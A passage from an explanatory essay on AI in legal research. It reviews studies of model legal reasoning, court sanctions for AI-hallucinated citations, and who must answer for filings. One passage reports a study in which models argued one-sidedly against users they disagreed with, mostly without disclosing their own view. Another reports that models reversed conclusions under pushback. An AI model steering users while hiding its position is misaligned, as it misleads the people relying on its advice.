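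The person checking the table should sample each column separately, because an overall average can hide bad classifications in one column behind nearly perfect dates in another. If she checks 60 randomly chosen cells in a column and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that column's cells are wrong. She has to check each cell against the judgment itself, and she should include cells marked "not stated", since omissions are the more common failure.

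That standard suits a study of 400 judgments, where 20 wrong cells may barely change the result, but not the manager's table. The table has only three rows, so the lawyer can check every court and date in minutes, and a single mistake about *Frank* would change her advice. A survey of 50 states falls between the two. A client may act on any one row, and the Westlaw and Lexis survey tools did poorly even at finding the provisions.

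When advice depends on a decision, a person needs to read that decision for the material facts, the rule and the holding. AI can prepare for this reading by listing every fact the court mentioned in its reasoning, with the page and the exact words, and highlighting those passages in the opinion. In *Post*, the list should include both the discharge and the pensions, and the lawyer would then decide which of them the court's result depended on.

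## Weighing authority and applying law to facts

Deciding which facts the result in *Post* depended on is a *legal judgement*, a choice between defensible answers about what the law means, how much weight a source has, or what to do with it. These judgements come up throughout legal research, often alongside similar-sounding questions that have a right answer.

| Where it enters | A legal judgement in the manager's case | A nearby question with a right answer |
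|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Should the memo ask whether the clause is void, or whether it is reasonable for her? | What does the clause forbid, and for how long? |
| Ranking conflicting authorities | Which department's reading of *Post* would the Court of Appeals prefer? | Which department's decisions bind a judge in Rochester? |
| Distinguishing an adverse case | Does closing a whole product line make her case different from *Frank*? | Which facts did the court in *Frank* mention? |
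| Reading an open-ended standard | Would a year out of her trade be unduly harsh? | What restrictions have New York courts upheld since 2019? |
| Making a novel argument | Is it fair to argue that the employer has nothing left to protect? | Has a New York court ever ruled on that argument? |
| Advising | Should she take the job? | On what date does the restriction end? |

A legal question is a lookup, however hard, if two competent lawyers with every relevant source and unlimited time would agree on the answer. Otherwise, it requires judgment. The US Department of Labor's unemployment insurance survey, compiled by attorneys, missed some provisions, but anyone shown a missed provision can see that it exists. *Post* takes less than an hour to read, but New York's appellate departments still disagree about it.

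Researchers need a more practical test for whether a legal question is hard. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, call a question hard if competent experts are likely to disagree about it, and they treat a dissent in an appeals court as a sign that it is hard. The sign is imperfect because a dissenting judge may be mistaken, and a unanimous court may have chosen between two good answers.

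People give two reasons for keeping legal judgements with a person: AI makes them badly, and they belong to the client and the lawyer no matter how well AI might make them.

### Testing the client's story

Clients usually frame the question themselves. The sales manager might say that the clause is void because the company laid her off. A lawyer who accepts this will look for decisions about dismissal without cause, while one who tests it will also ask which customers she dealt with and whether she signed anything when she left.

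*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models question what clients tell them. Legal experts wrote two versions of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one with what the client believed and one with what the court found. Software played the client, using only the client's version. Each model could ask up to ten rounds of questions before writing a memo, and other AI models graded the results.

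GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, recorded 84% of the relevant facts but covered only 58% of the follow-up questions the experts considered necessary. It scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Models often repeated the client's theory in the memo without testing it. They also did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk, who are the clients most in need of guidance. The clients were simulated and newer models may ask better questions, but for now a lawyer should not let a chatbot conduct the first interview alone.

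### A war crimes appeal

The evidence on weighing authority is more favorable to AI. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A tribunal had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at the crimes.

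The experiment varied the earlier decision that participants received and the defendant's character. The decision supported either the conviction or its reversal. The defendant either regretted the war and joined a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The designers considered his character legally irrelevant, although remorse might be evidence of his intentions. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

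The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

| | Precedent for conviction | Precedent for reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character. The judges did the opposite, although none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The earlier decision was persuasive, not binding, so none of the groups had to follow it. GPT-4o upheld most convictions even when precedent supported reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect it has a bias towards affirming.

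They lean towards thinking GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it decided like students. That inference is weak, because a student without a judge's experience can still read a precedent correctly. They also accept that there is no objective standard for who decided better. Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, doubts that human judges are a good model at all, arguing that the dominant strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning.

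Unlike a judge, a lawyer advising a client needs to know what the judge is likely to do, including for reasons that no opinion will record. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, and it did badly. When precedent supported the conviction, 40% of the real judges upheld it for the sympathetic defendant and all of them upheld it for the unsympathetic one. GPT-4o predicted that 18 of the 25 (72%) would uphold it for either defendant. Only a few judges saw each version of the case, so the real rates are uncertain, but GPT-4o gave almost the same prediction for all four versions.

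One possible explanation is that models learn about judging from opinions and textbooks, which give the official reasons for decisions. A lawyer who has often appeared before a Rochester judge may know how that judge treats people who have lost their jobs, and a model is unlikely to find that in a database.

Newer models gave mixed results when they decided the same appeal. In eight sets of runs, the models could read the full documents instead of summaries. Sympathy made a difference in four of these, and in one of the four the model was harder on the sympathetic defendant.

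### A rule, a standard and a damages cap

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case and a newer model, GPT-5. A passenger had been severely injured in a car crash, and a court had valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The only question was which state's law applied.

In half the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the crash applies. In the others, it sat in South Dakota, which has an open-ended standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. The original experimenters took this to mean the state where both the passenger and the driver lived. They also varied where the crash happened and which party was more sympathetic.

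GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had decided the case earlier gave it 52% of the time. They did better under the rule, averaging about 77% across the Wyoming versions and 45% across the South Dakota ones. Sympathy for either party had no clear effect, but the judges seemed to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, compared with 46% in the expected answers.

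Applying the Wyoming rule is close to looking up an answer, and GPT-5 did it better than the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks. But Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, because the cases and commentary allow a court to depart from the law of the shared home state for several reasons. One judge found so many connections with Kansas, including the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment, that the shared home in Nebraska seemed "trivial". If that reading is defensible, GPT-5's perfect score in the South Dakota versions shows only that it always chose the same defensible answer.

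When the crash happened in Nebraska, both people lived in Kansas, and the case was in South Dakota, GPT-5 always applied the Kansas cap on damages. Among the judges, 82% applied Nebraska law when the passenger was the sympathetic party, and 67% did when the driver was. A lawyer who relied on GPT-5's conclusion might have advised the passenger to settle for about $250,000, even though most of these judges would have let her recover $750,000.

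A score for "following the law" can be misleading, as the results for other models show. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, but only because it always applied the law of the shared home state, which was the expected answer in South Dakota and the wrong one in Wyoming.

### Different answers to the same question

GPT-5 may have been too consistent, but other models have changed their answers too often when asked the same question again. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models which side should win each of 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split. They asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

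A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time, so the variation is not an error in the way an invented case is. Human judges had also disagreed on these questions. The danger is that a lawyer who asks once will see one answer, with no sign that the model could as easily have given the other.

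A model can give the same answer every time even when the law is unsettled. Claude 3.5 chose the same side all 20 times on 447 of 500 questions that had each divided a panel of judges. Asking a second model helps less than it might seem to, because the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time but with the actual court only 46% to 54% of the time.

These models are now old, but somewhat newer ones have also changed their answers for reasons unrelated to law. Suttle and Lillis had some AI models write arguments for each side in 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had others decide who should win. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in 58% for one small model.

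Arguing with a model can also change its answer, so a lawyer who argues with a chatbot until it agrees may learn nothing about the strength of her case. Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against its earlier conclusion. When they didn't mention that conclusion, the model reversed it in 11% to 18% of trials, depending on its settings. When the conversation included its first answer, it did so in 55% to 66%. GPT-5.1, by contrast, was less likely to change its position when the conversation included its first answer.

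Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered 138 losses, wording each question in nine ways. One loss involved a satellite navigation system that might or might not be a car "accessory". A model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and loss. The researchers warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want.

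That result probably exaggerates the problem for current products. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond the initial stage, and some wordings had double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings for about half of the losses. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five newer families of models gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten reworded pairs, but these were moral questions and ten pairs is a small sample.

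*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes testing whether a model changes its answer when a legally relevant fact changes and keeps it when an irrelevant one does. A lawyer can try this in a few minutes. For example, the answer should change if the manager is in Manhattan rather than Rochester, but not if the employer's arguments come before hers.

Some AI models are bad at some tasks that require legal judgement, but they are improving. Models still often give incomplete answers when authorities conflict, which is a good reason for caution today. But a rule that reserves legal judgement for people only because AI lacks the skill would have to change whenever a model acquired it.

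### Whose risk it is

The other reason for reserving these choices would apply even to a perfect model. Suppose two lawyers agree that there is a 70% chance that a Rochester judge would refuse to enforce the manager's non-compete. On illustrative figures, the rival's job would bring her $160,000 over the year. If the judge enforced the clause early on, she would end the year $30,000 in debt after legal costs. A job in another industry would pay $90,000. The expected value of joining the rival is

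0.7 × $160,000 − 0.3 × $30,000 = $103,000

Joining the rival is better on average, and would be at any chance of winning above about 63%. A client with savings might reasonably take that risk, while one who would lose her home if she ended the year in debt might reasonably refuse it. More legal research can't settle the choice for either of them, because it depends on how much each can afford to lose.

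This argument applies better to some judgements than to others. The manager's savings affect how confident she should be in a reading of *Post* before acting on it, and so how cautiously the lawyer should advise her, but they do not make one reading more faithful to the opinion than another.

One objection is that a client could tell the model about her savings, her mortgage and how much risk she will accept, and it could then take these into account more consistently than a tired lawyer would.

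Telling a model how to decide may not have the intended effect, as Posner and Saran found with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. They told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The defendant's character still made no significant difference, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who accepts that policy and morality influence judges, it upheld the conviction every time and defended that result with policy arguments.

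More recent models also differ in how they respond to a user's stated preference. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions with no correct answer. The study first made each model pick a side, then asked it for help with the decision while stating which way the user leaned. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, one argued for the side it had picked, and two usually gave no verdict.

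When the user leaned against the side that the model had picked, 46% of replies to hypothetical versions of the questions criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user and the model agreed. Of all the replies that did this, 85% never disclosed that the model had a view of its own. None of the questions was a legal problem, and the users stated a leaning rather than explaining an aim. A good adviser sometimes disagrees with a client, but the client needs to know whether the advice reflects her priorities or the adviser's, and these replies rarely made that clear.

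All six models argued either side at nearly full strength when asked to. A lawyer can therefore get more dependable help by asking for the best case for each side, in separate conversations, than by asking what the client should do. She should also avoid telling the model the client's aims while it is still searching for authorities. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) identifies the risk that a model told to act in a role, such as defence attorney, will leave out legally relevant information that does not suit that role.

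Better models could overcome all of these problems, so the more lasting reply concerns what it takes to tell a model one's aims. The manager may not know how she ranks a secure income against work she enjoys until she has seen what she could lose with each option, and working out that ranking is most of the decision. Once she has said she will not accept more than a 20% chance of ending the year in debt, a model or a pocket calculator can do the rest, but she has already made the choice. The objection shows that AI can do the calculation and help her see the options, but not that anyone else can set her priorities.

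On this view, the decision about the job belongs to the client, and the lawyer should make sure the client understands the risk. The lawyer makes other choices, such as which arguments she is willing to put before a court. A worker who cannot afford a lawyer could use a model to think through the same decision, and it would still be hers. Her main risk would be getting an answer based on her own account of the facts, without the questions a lawyer would have asked.

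### An argument the lawyer had not considered

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, propose a division of labour for science that also helps with law. The researcher formulates the problem, chooses and revises the approach, examines the evidence, and decides whether to present the result. Other people or AI systems can do the remaining work. Their central condition for presenting a claim *g* is

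P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

P(g) = 1 means that someone presents the claim as warranted. V(g) = 1 means that the necessary checking, under human control, is complete. R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting the claim, and it must not be empty. The framework also records AI's share of the work on a scale from 0 to 1, but that number is not part of the condition, so a claim produced entirely by AI has to meet the same requirements as one produced by a person.

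Completing the checks does not prove the claim or oblige anyone to present it. A person who signs without having real control over the work does not satisfy the framework. Stoyanov and Ilieva offer principles but no evidence that following them reduces errors.

The division is easy to apply when AI looks for the answer to a lawyer's question, but harder when AI changes the question. Suppose the sales manager's contract also lets the company withhold commissions it already owes her if she joins a competitor. Her lawyer has focused on whether she can take the job. An AI system proposes arguing that commissions are earned pay, like the pensions in *Post*, so she should still be owed them even if a Rochester judge enforces the non-compete.

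It is more sensible to read "formulating the problem" as having the authority and understanding to adopt, change or reject the new question than as thinking of every question first. The second reading would require the lawyer to discard an argument that might help her client. The framework supports the first reading, because under it the source of an idea doesn't matter and researchers should return to planning when their checks turn up something new. Stoyanov and Ilieva say that a researcher must understand the essential evidence and reasoning well enough to explain and defend the claim, but need not be able to rediscover every step.

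Adopting the argument therefore means starting part of the research again. The lawyer has to reread *Post* to see whether the court's reasoning depended on something specific to pensions. She has to search for later decisions on commissions, bonuses and other deferred pay, including any that rejected the comparison. If she finds none, the argument may be new, or she may have missed a case that defeats it. She also has to answer the employer's best reply, which might be that the commissions were conditional from the start, so the manager never fully earned them.

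The framework fits law less well in two ways. First, it treats checking as either complete or incomplete, but deciding that a legal search is complete requires judgement. Second, a scientist who presents a claim as warranted is saying that the evidence supports it, while a lawyer may properly make an argument she expects to lose, provided it has a reasonable basis in existing law or in a good-faith case for extending it. She has to vouch that the argument is fair to make.

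The lawyer and the manager then have to decide whether to use the argument. Raising the commissions early might strengthen their position in a settlement, or it might prompt the company to withhold money it would otherwise have paid. The lawyer is not ready to make the argument in court until she can explain it to a colleague without the AI's text in front of her, starting with its weakest point, so she should try this before they decide.

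## Why a named person must answer for the research

If the sales manager's lawyer puts the argument about commissions in a brief, she has to sign it. From then on the court, the client and the bar authorities will treat every statement of law in it as hers, including any that an AI system wrote. The case for this arrangement is an argument in four steps:

1. Someone must answer to the court and the client for each statement of law.
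2. Courts, regulators and clients can sanction, discipline or sue only a person or a firm.
3. Holding a person responsible is fair only if that person was able to check the work.
4. So a person with the competence, time and power to change the work must check it.

The first three steps do not quite establish the fourth. They show that the responsible person must be able to check the research, but a lawyer who can check it may still not do so. The fourth step also depends on a duty to check, which court and professional rules impose.

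### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing in a civil case in an American federal trial court. By presenting a filing, the lawyer certifies that she has made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" and that the filing's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing that law. New York's state courts, where the manager's dispute would probably go, have a similar rule.

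The Supreme Court explained how personal this duty is in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). A trial judge had made a law firm pay for a baseless filing that one of its partners had signed. The Court held that, as Rule 11 then stood, only the signer could be sanctioned. It reasoned that a lawyer who signs a paper represents that he has applied his own judgement to it, a task he cannot leave to a partner or a trusted subordinate. Since a 1993 amendment, firms normally share responsibility for a violation, but the signer's own duty remains.

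*Pavelic* does not require the signer to do all the research herself. Under the official notes to Rule 11, how much inquiry is reasonable depends on factors such as how much time the signer had and whether she depended on another lawyer. She can therefore delegate the search and some of the checking, but she has to decide for herself whether the paper is fit to file.

Professional rules cover work that never reaches a court. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted with changes. They require lawyers to be competent, to be candid with courts, and to supervise junior lawyers and "nonlawyer assistance". In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA applied these duties to generative AI. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, quotes the ABA's advice that the right degree of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool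 and the specific task". A client who loses money because of careless advice can also sue for negligence, even if nothing was filed in court.

These duties treat the two kinds of error differently. If the manager's lawyer cites an invented case, she has made a false statement to the court, and a judge can punish her for it. If she leaves out *Frank*, the result depends on what she knew. The Model Rules require a lawyer to disclose controlling authority that she knows of and that directly contradicts her client's position, if the other side has not cited it. A lawyer whose AI system never found *Frank* has not broken that rule, but she may still have breached her duty to be competent or to make a reasonable inquiry.

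### How courts have responded

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. One did the research with ChatGPT, and the other signed the filing without checking it. The filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of cases like this one, records the lawyers' explanation that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, based on both the original mistake and their "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements after the challenge.

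Three years later, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) dealt with a brief whose errors were harder to see. Heather Hersh had signed a reply brief in the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Most of the authorities were real, but the judges listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. For example, the brief described one decision as reversing a sanction that the court had upheld. Hersh first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the false quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and they did not believe her claim that she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs.

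Hersh's side had already won the appeal when the court fined her. The duty therefore applies whether or not the errors make the client lose the case. Because of the errors, the judges still had to spend time searching for the supposed sources themselves.

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit imposed much heavier penalties without establishing that the lawyers had used AI. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports that two Tennessee lawyers had filed more than 24 fake citations, along with others to sources that lacked the quoted words or did not support the point. The court asked who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers "did not seriously respond". They argued that the questions intruded on confidential communications and work, but the court disagreed. A lawyer should therefore expect to describe her checking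 to a judge, which will be easier if she kept a record.

The Seventh Circuit was milder in *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), an immigration appeal. Bobb (2026) explains in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* that the brief contained a few invented citations in its section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeals court examines the decision under appeal. The judges accepted that the errors had not affected the merits and that the lawyer had sincerely taken responsibility.

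| Case | Errors | Response when challenged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | At least six invented decisions | Stood by them and submitted fake copies | $5,000 between two lawyers and their firm, and letters to the client and the judges falsely named |
| *Fletcher* (February 2026) | 16 invented quotations, five other misstatements | Evasive about using AI | $2,500 |
| *Whiting* (2026) | More than 24 fake citations, and others that were misused | Defied the court's order to explain | Opponents' legal fees, double costs, and $15,000 each |
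| *Dec* (March 2026) | A few invented citations on a side issue | Accepted responsibility | Admonishment |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) | AI errors that the lawyers moved to correct | Did not disclose the AI use in the correction | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

The number of errors explains little of the difference between these penalties. In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the courts wrote that more candour would or might have led to a lighter sanction, and the lawyers in *Whiting* had been disciplined before for lack of candour. The stakes matter too. Bobb contrasts *Dec* with *Farris*, a publicly funded criminal appeal decided four days later, in which the Sixth Circuit held the lawyer personally responsible for a draft his staff had produced with CoCounsel.

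Fines alone give lawyers a weak reason to check. Vaquill AI counted 158 US decisions in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer and recorded a dollar amount, and the median was $3,000. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours, worth $900 to the lawyer. If she risked only a $3,000 fine, checking would save her money only if more than 30% of unchecked briefs led to a fine. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* treats the penalties as already outweighing the effort, which is plausible only if they include her other possible losses, such as her reputation, the client and her licence. She could also have to pay the other side's costs. The largest amount Vaquill AI found was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support, and the judge called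 it a cover-up.

### Why the software or its vendor cannot take the lawyer's place

These penalties work because the person has something to lose. An AI system has no money and no licence, and neither English nor American law treats it as a legal person. A court can also stop a lawyer from appearing before it. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights did this to a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes. No comparable penalty would work on a model. Its developer could retrain it, which might prevent further errors but would not compensate anyone for the harm already done.

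The company that sells the model, however, has money, and customers can sue it. The second step of the argument therefore shows only that some person or firm must answer for the research, not that the lawyer must.

There are good reasons to make vendors share the cost. A vendor can learn its product's error rate far more easily than a customer can, and one improvement protects every user. A text search can find errors like the three false quotations in *Farris*, and building that search into the product would probably cost less in total than having each customer run it. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn adds that many lawyers in the reported cases had not understood that the tools could be wrong, and argues that vendors must not oversell them. A vendor that advertises its citations as free of hallucinations has a weak case for blaming customers who believed the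 claim.

A claim against a vendor would still face obstacles. Software contracts commonly cap damages and make the user responsible for checking the output. The manager is not a party to her lawyer's contract with the vendor, so she would need another legal basis to sue. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, has drafted a statement on liability for harm caused by AI (Pratt, 2026, *Lawyers using AI*).

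Even if vendors bore much of the liability for errors, a person would still have to check the research. Compensation would not give the manager back the months of work she lost to an injunction. The vendor also doesn't know whether she signed a severance agreement or how much risk she told her lawyer she would accept. Shared liability would give vendors a reason to prevent mechanical errors, but someone who knows the case would still have to decide whether the argument is right for it.

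### Who had a fair chance to check

The person who signs has often not done the work, so the third step raises the practical question of whether they must still answer for it. The High Court in England took a strict view in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a claim about housing for a homeless man, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist.

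The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It compared this duty to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and called on the profession's leaders, including heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners, to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers comply.

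A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. Having little time to check the brief did not excuse his breach, though it seems to have spared him a sanction.

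#### Delegation after *Mazur*

English courts have recently considered what a lawyer may delegate to other people. A law firm sued two people, who objected that an employee not authorised to conduct litigation was running the case against them. In 2025 a High Court judge held that such employees could support an authorised solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. On that view, many firms had been letting their staff commit a criminal offence.

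The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on March 31, 2026. In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*, Sir Colin Birss (2026) split the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" in two. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and to "carry on" means to direct, control and be responsible for them. An employee can therefore perform any of the tasks for an authorised lawyer, as long as the lawyer remains responsible and supervises properly.

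Birss wrote that proper supervision of some work will need approval in advance, while for routine work it may be enough to meet the employee regularly and sample the results. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) published new supervision guidance in June. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that it grew from nine pages to 24. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people are exercising their responsibility for the key formal steps and strategic decisions.

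*Mazur* is about human employees, so it does not settle what a firm may delegate to software. Much legal research also falls outside it, because pre-litigation work and legal advice are unlikely to count as conducting litigation. But its reasoning challenges the fourth step of the accountability argument. If a lawyer can answer for hundreds of routine debt claims after reading a sample, then being responsible for work does not always require checking every item.

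*Ayinde* and *Mazur* are compatible if the amount of checking depends on the work. Sampling suits document review and large batches of similar claims, but a partner who had sampled ten other briefs that month would have learned little about the manager's brief. The fourth step should therefore require a check adequate for the particular work, which for a statement of law in a court filing means opening the source.

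#### Reviewers who only absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner after its autopilot disconnected.

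A law firm could easily build something similar. In the earlier illustrative figures, checking the citations in an AI memo took 50 minutes, and adding a second search brought the total to 200. A junior lawyer who works an eight-hour day has time to do both for two memos. If the firm sends her six, she has 80 minutes for each, which is enough to check the citations but not to look for missing cases. It would be fair to hold her responsible for an invented citation in one of those memos but not for the absence of *Frank*, although her initials would be on the memo either way.

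This objection counts against sham review, not the accountability argument, which already requires that the responsible person be able to check the research. But it does change who should answer when she could not check it. The partner who set the quota could have lowered it, and several rules already cover people in that position. Rule 11 normally makes the firm jointly responsible, the Model Rules require partners to supervise, and Opinion 512 adds that managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on the use of generative AI. In *Mata*, the firm shared the fine, but in *Fletcher*, the court sanctioned only Hersh, the one lawyer who had signed, who was also a managing attorney of her firm.

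Reviewers also differ in how much control they have. A lawyer with her own practice can refuse a case or ask the court for more time, while the junior lawyer with six memos may be able to do neither. Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. These figures do not show that lawyers in small practices make such mistakes more often, because small practices are very common in the United States. But in many of these cases, no partner had set an impossible quota. The lawyers were often short of time and money, which helps explain why they failed to check their filings but is a weaker excuse for it.

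A firm can test its review process by asking whether the reviewer has ever delayed or rejected a memo, and what happened when she did. If she has no practical way to stop a memo, the firm should name someone who can.

### New rules on verification

Courts disagree about whether AI calls for new rules. The Fifth Circuit, which later decided *Fletcher*, considered requiring filers to certify either that no generative AI was used to prepare a document or that a person had checked the AI-generated text. It received 13 comments, many objecting that lawyers already had to file accurate documents. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder of the existing duty instead.

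According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court adopted a rule in late May 2026 requiring filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, which avoids a weakness in the Fifth Circuit's proposal. A lawyer does not have to work out whether a search engine with an AI summary counts as using AI, and a judge does not have to prove what software a lawyer used, which the Sixth Circuit never managed to do in *Whiting*.

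The rule adds little to lawyers' existing duties, and a careless lawyer may sign the verification as carelessly as the brief. It is useful mainly as a reminder just before filing. It also doesn't address omissions, so a brief for the manager that left out *Frank* would appear to satisfy it.

Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* describes an interim report from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England. The report proposes that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in most court documents, as long as each one names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The exception is witness statements for trial, where lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare them. Birss, who wrote the main judgment in *Mazur*, chairs the group behind the proposal. Both the judgment and the proposal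 allow a lawyer to use help as long as everyone can see who answers for the result.

### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database listed 2,334 decisions worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

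The fall is encouraging but hard to interpret. The counts for the latest quarters may still rise as people report decisions that he has missed. The kind of error may also be changing. Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the errors are now often false quotations or statements attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. If opponents and judges miss more of these, the count could fall while the number of false statements stays the same.

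The database cannot show how often AI research goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. The database also includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing way and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, errors that a lawyer corrected before a judge wrote about them, and errors in advice that never reached a court. It will rarely include omissions either.

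The database also includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. When Vaquill AI downloaded the data in October, 587 of the 1,492 US entries involved a lawyer, and 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. The rest include warnings and orders to explain.

Other counts differ because they use different definitions. UNC Law Library reports that in early June, when Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for suspected hallucinations and Westlaw had flagged 797. In the United Kingdom, Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute between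 Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

### People without lawyers

Of the 1,492 US entries in October, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves. The accountability argument fits them badly. Rule 11 does apply to them, because they sign their own filings, and a Mississippi court ordered one to pay the costs his fabricated citations had caused Amazon. But the third step often fails, because many lack the training to tell a holding from a side remark and cannot afford a commercial database.

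People who represent themselves in England also have fewer options for delegating. In *Mazur*, Birss confirmed that they have a personal right to conduct their own litigation but cannot pass it to an unauthorised third party. The rule prevents an unqualified adviser from taking over a case, but it also makes the litigant solely responsible for research that they are the least able to check.

Banning AI for these litigants would be a poor solution. Without it, a dismissed worker who cannot afford a lawyer would have to find *Frank* by herself, and a chatbot that is right most of the time may be the best legal help she can get. Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of these people.

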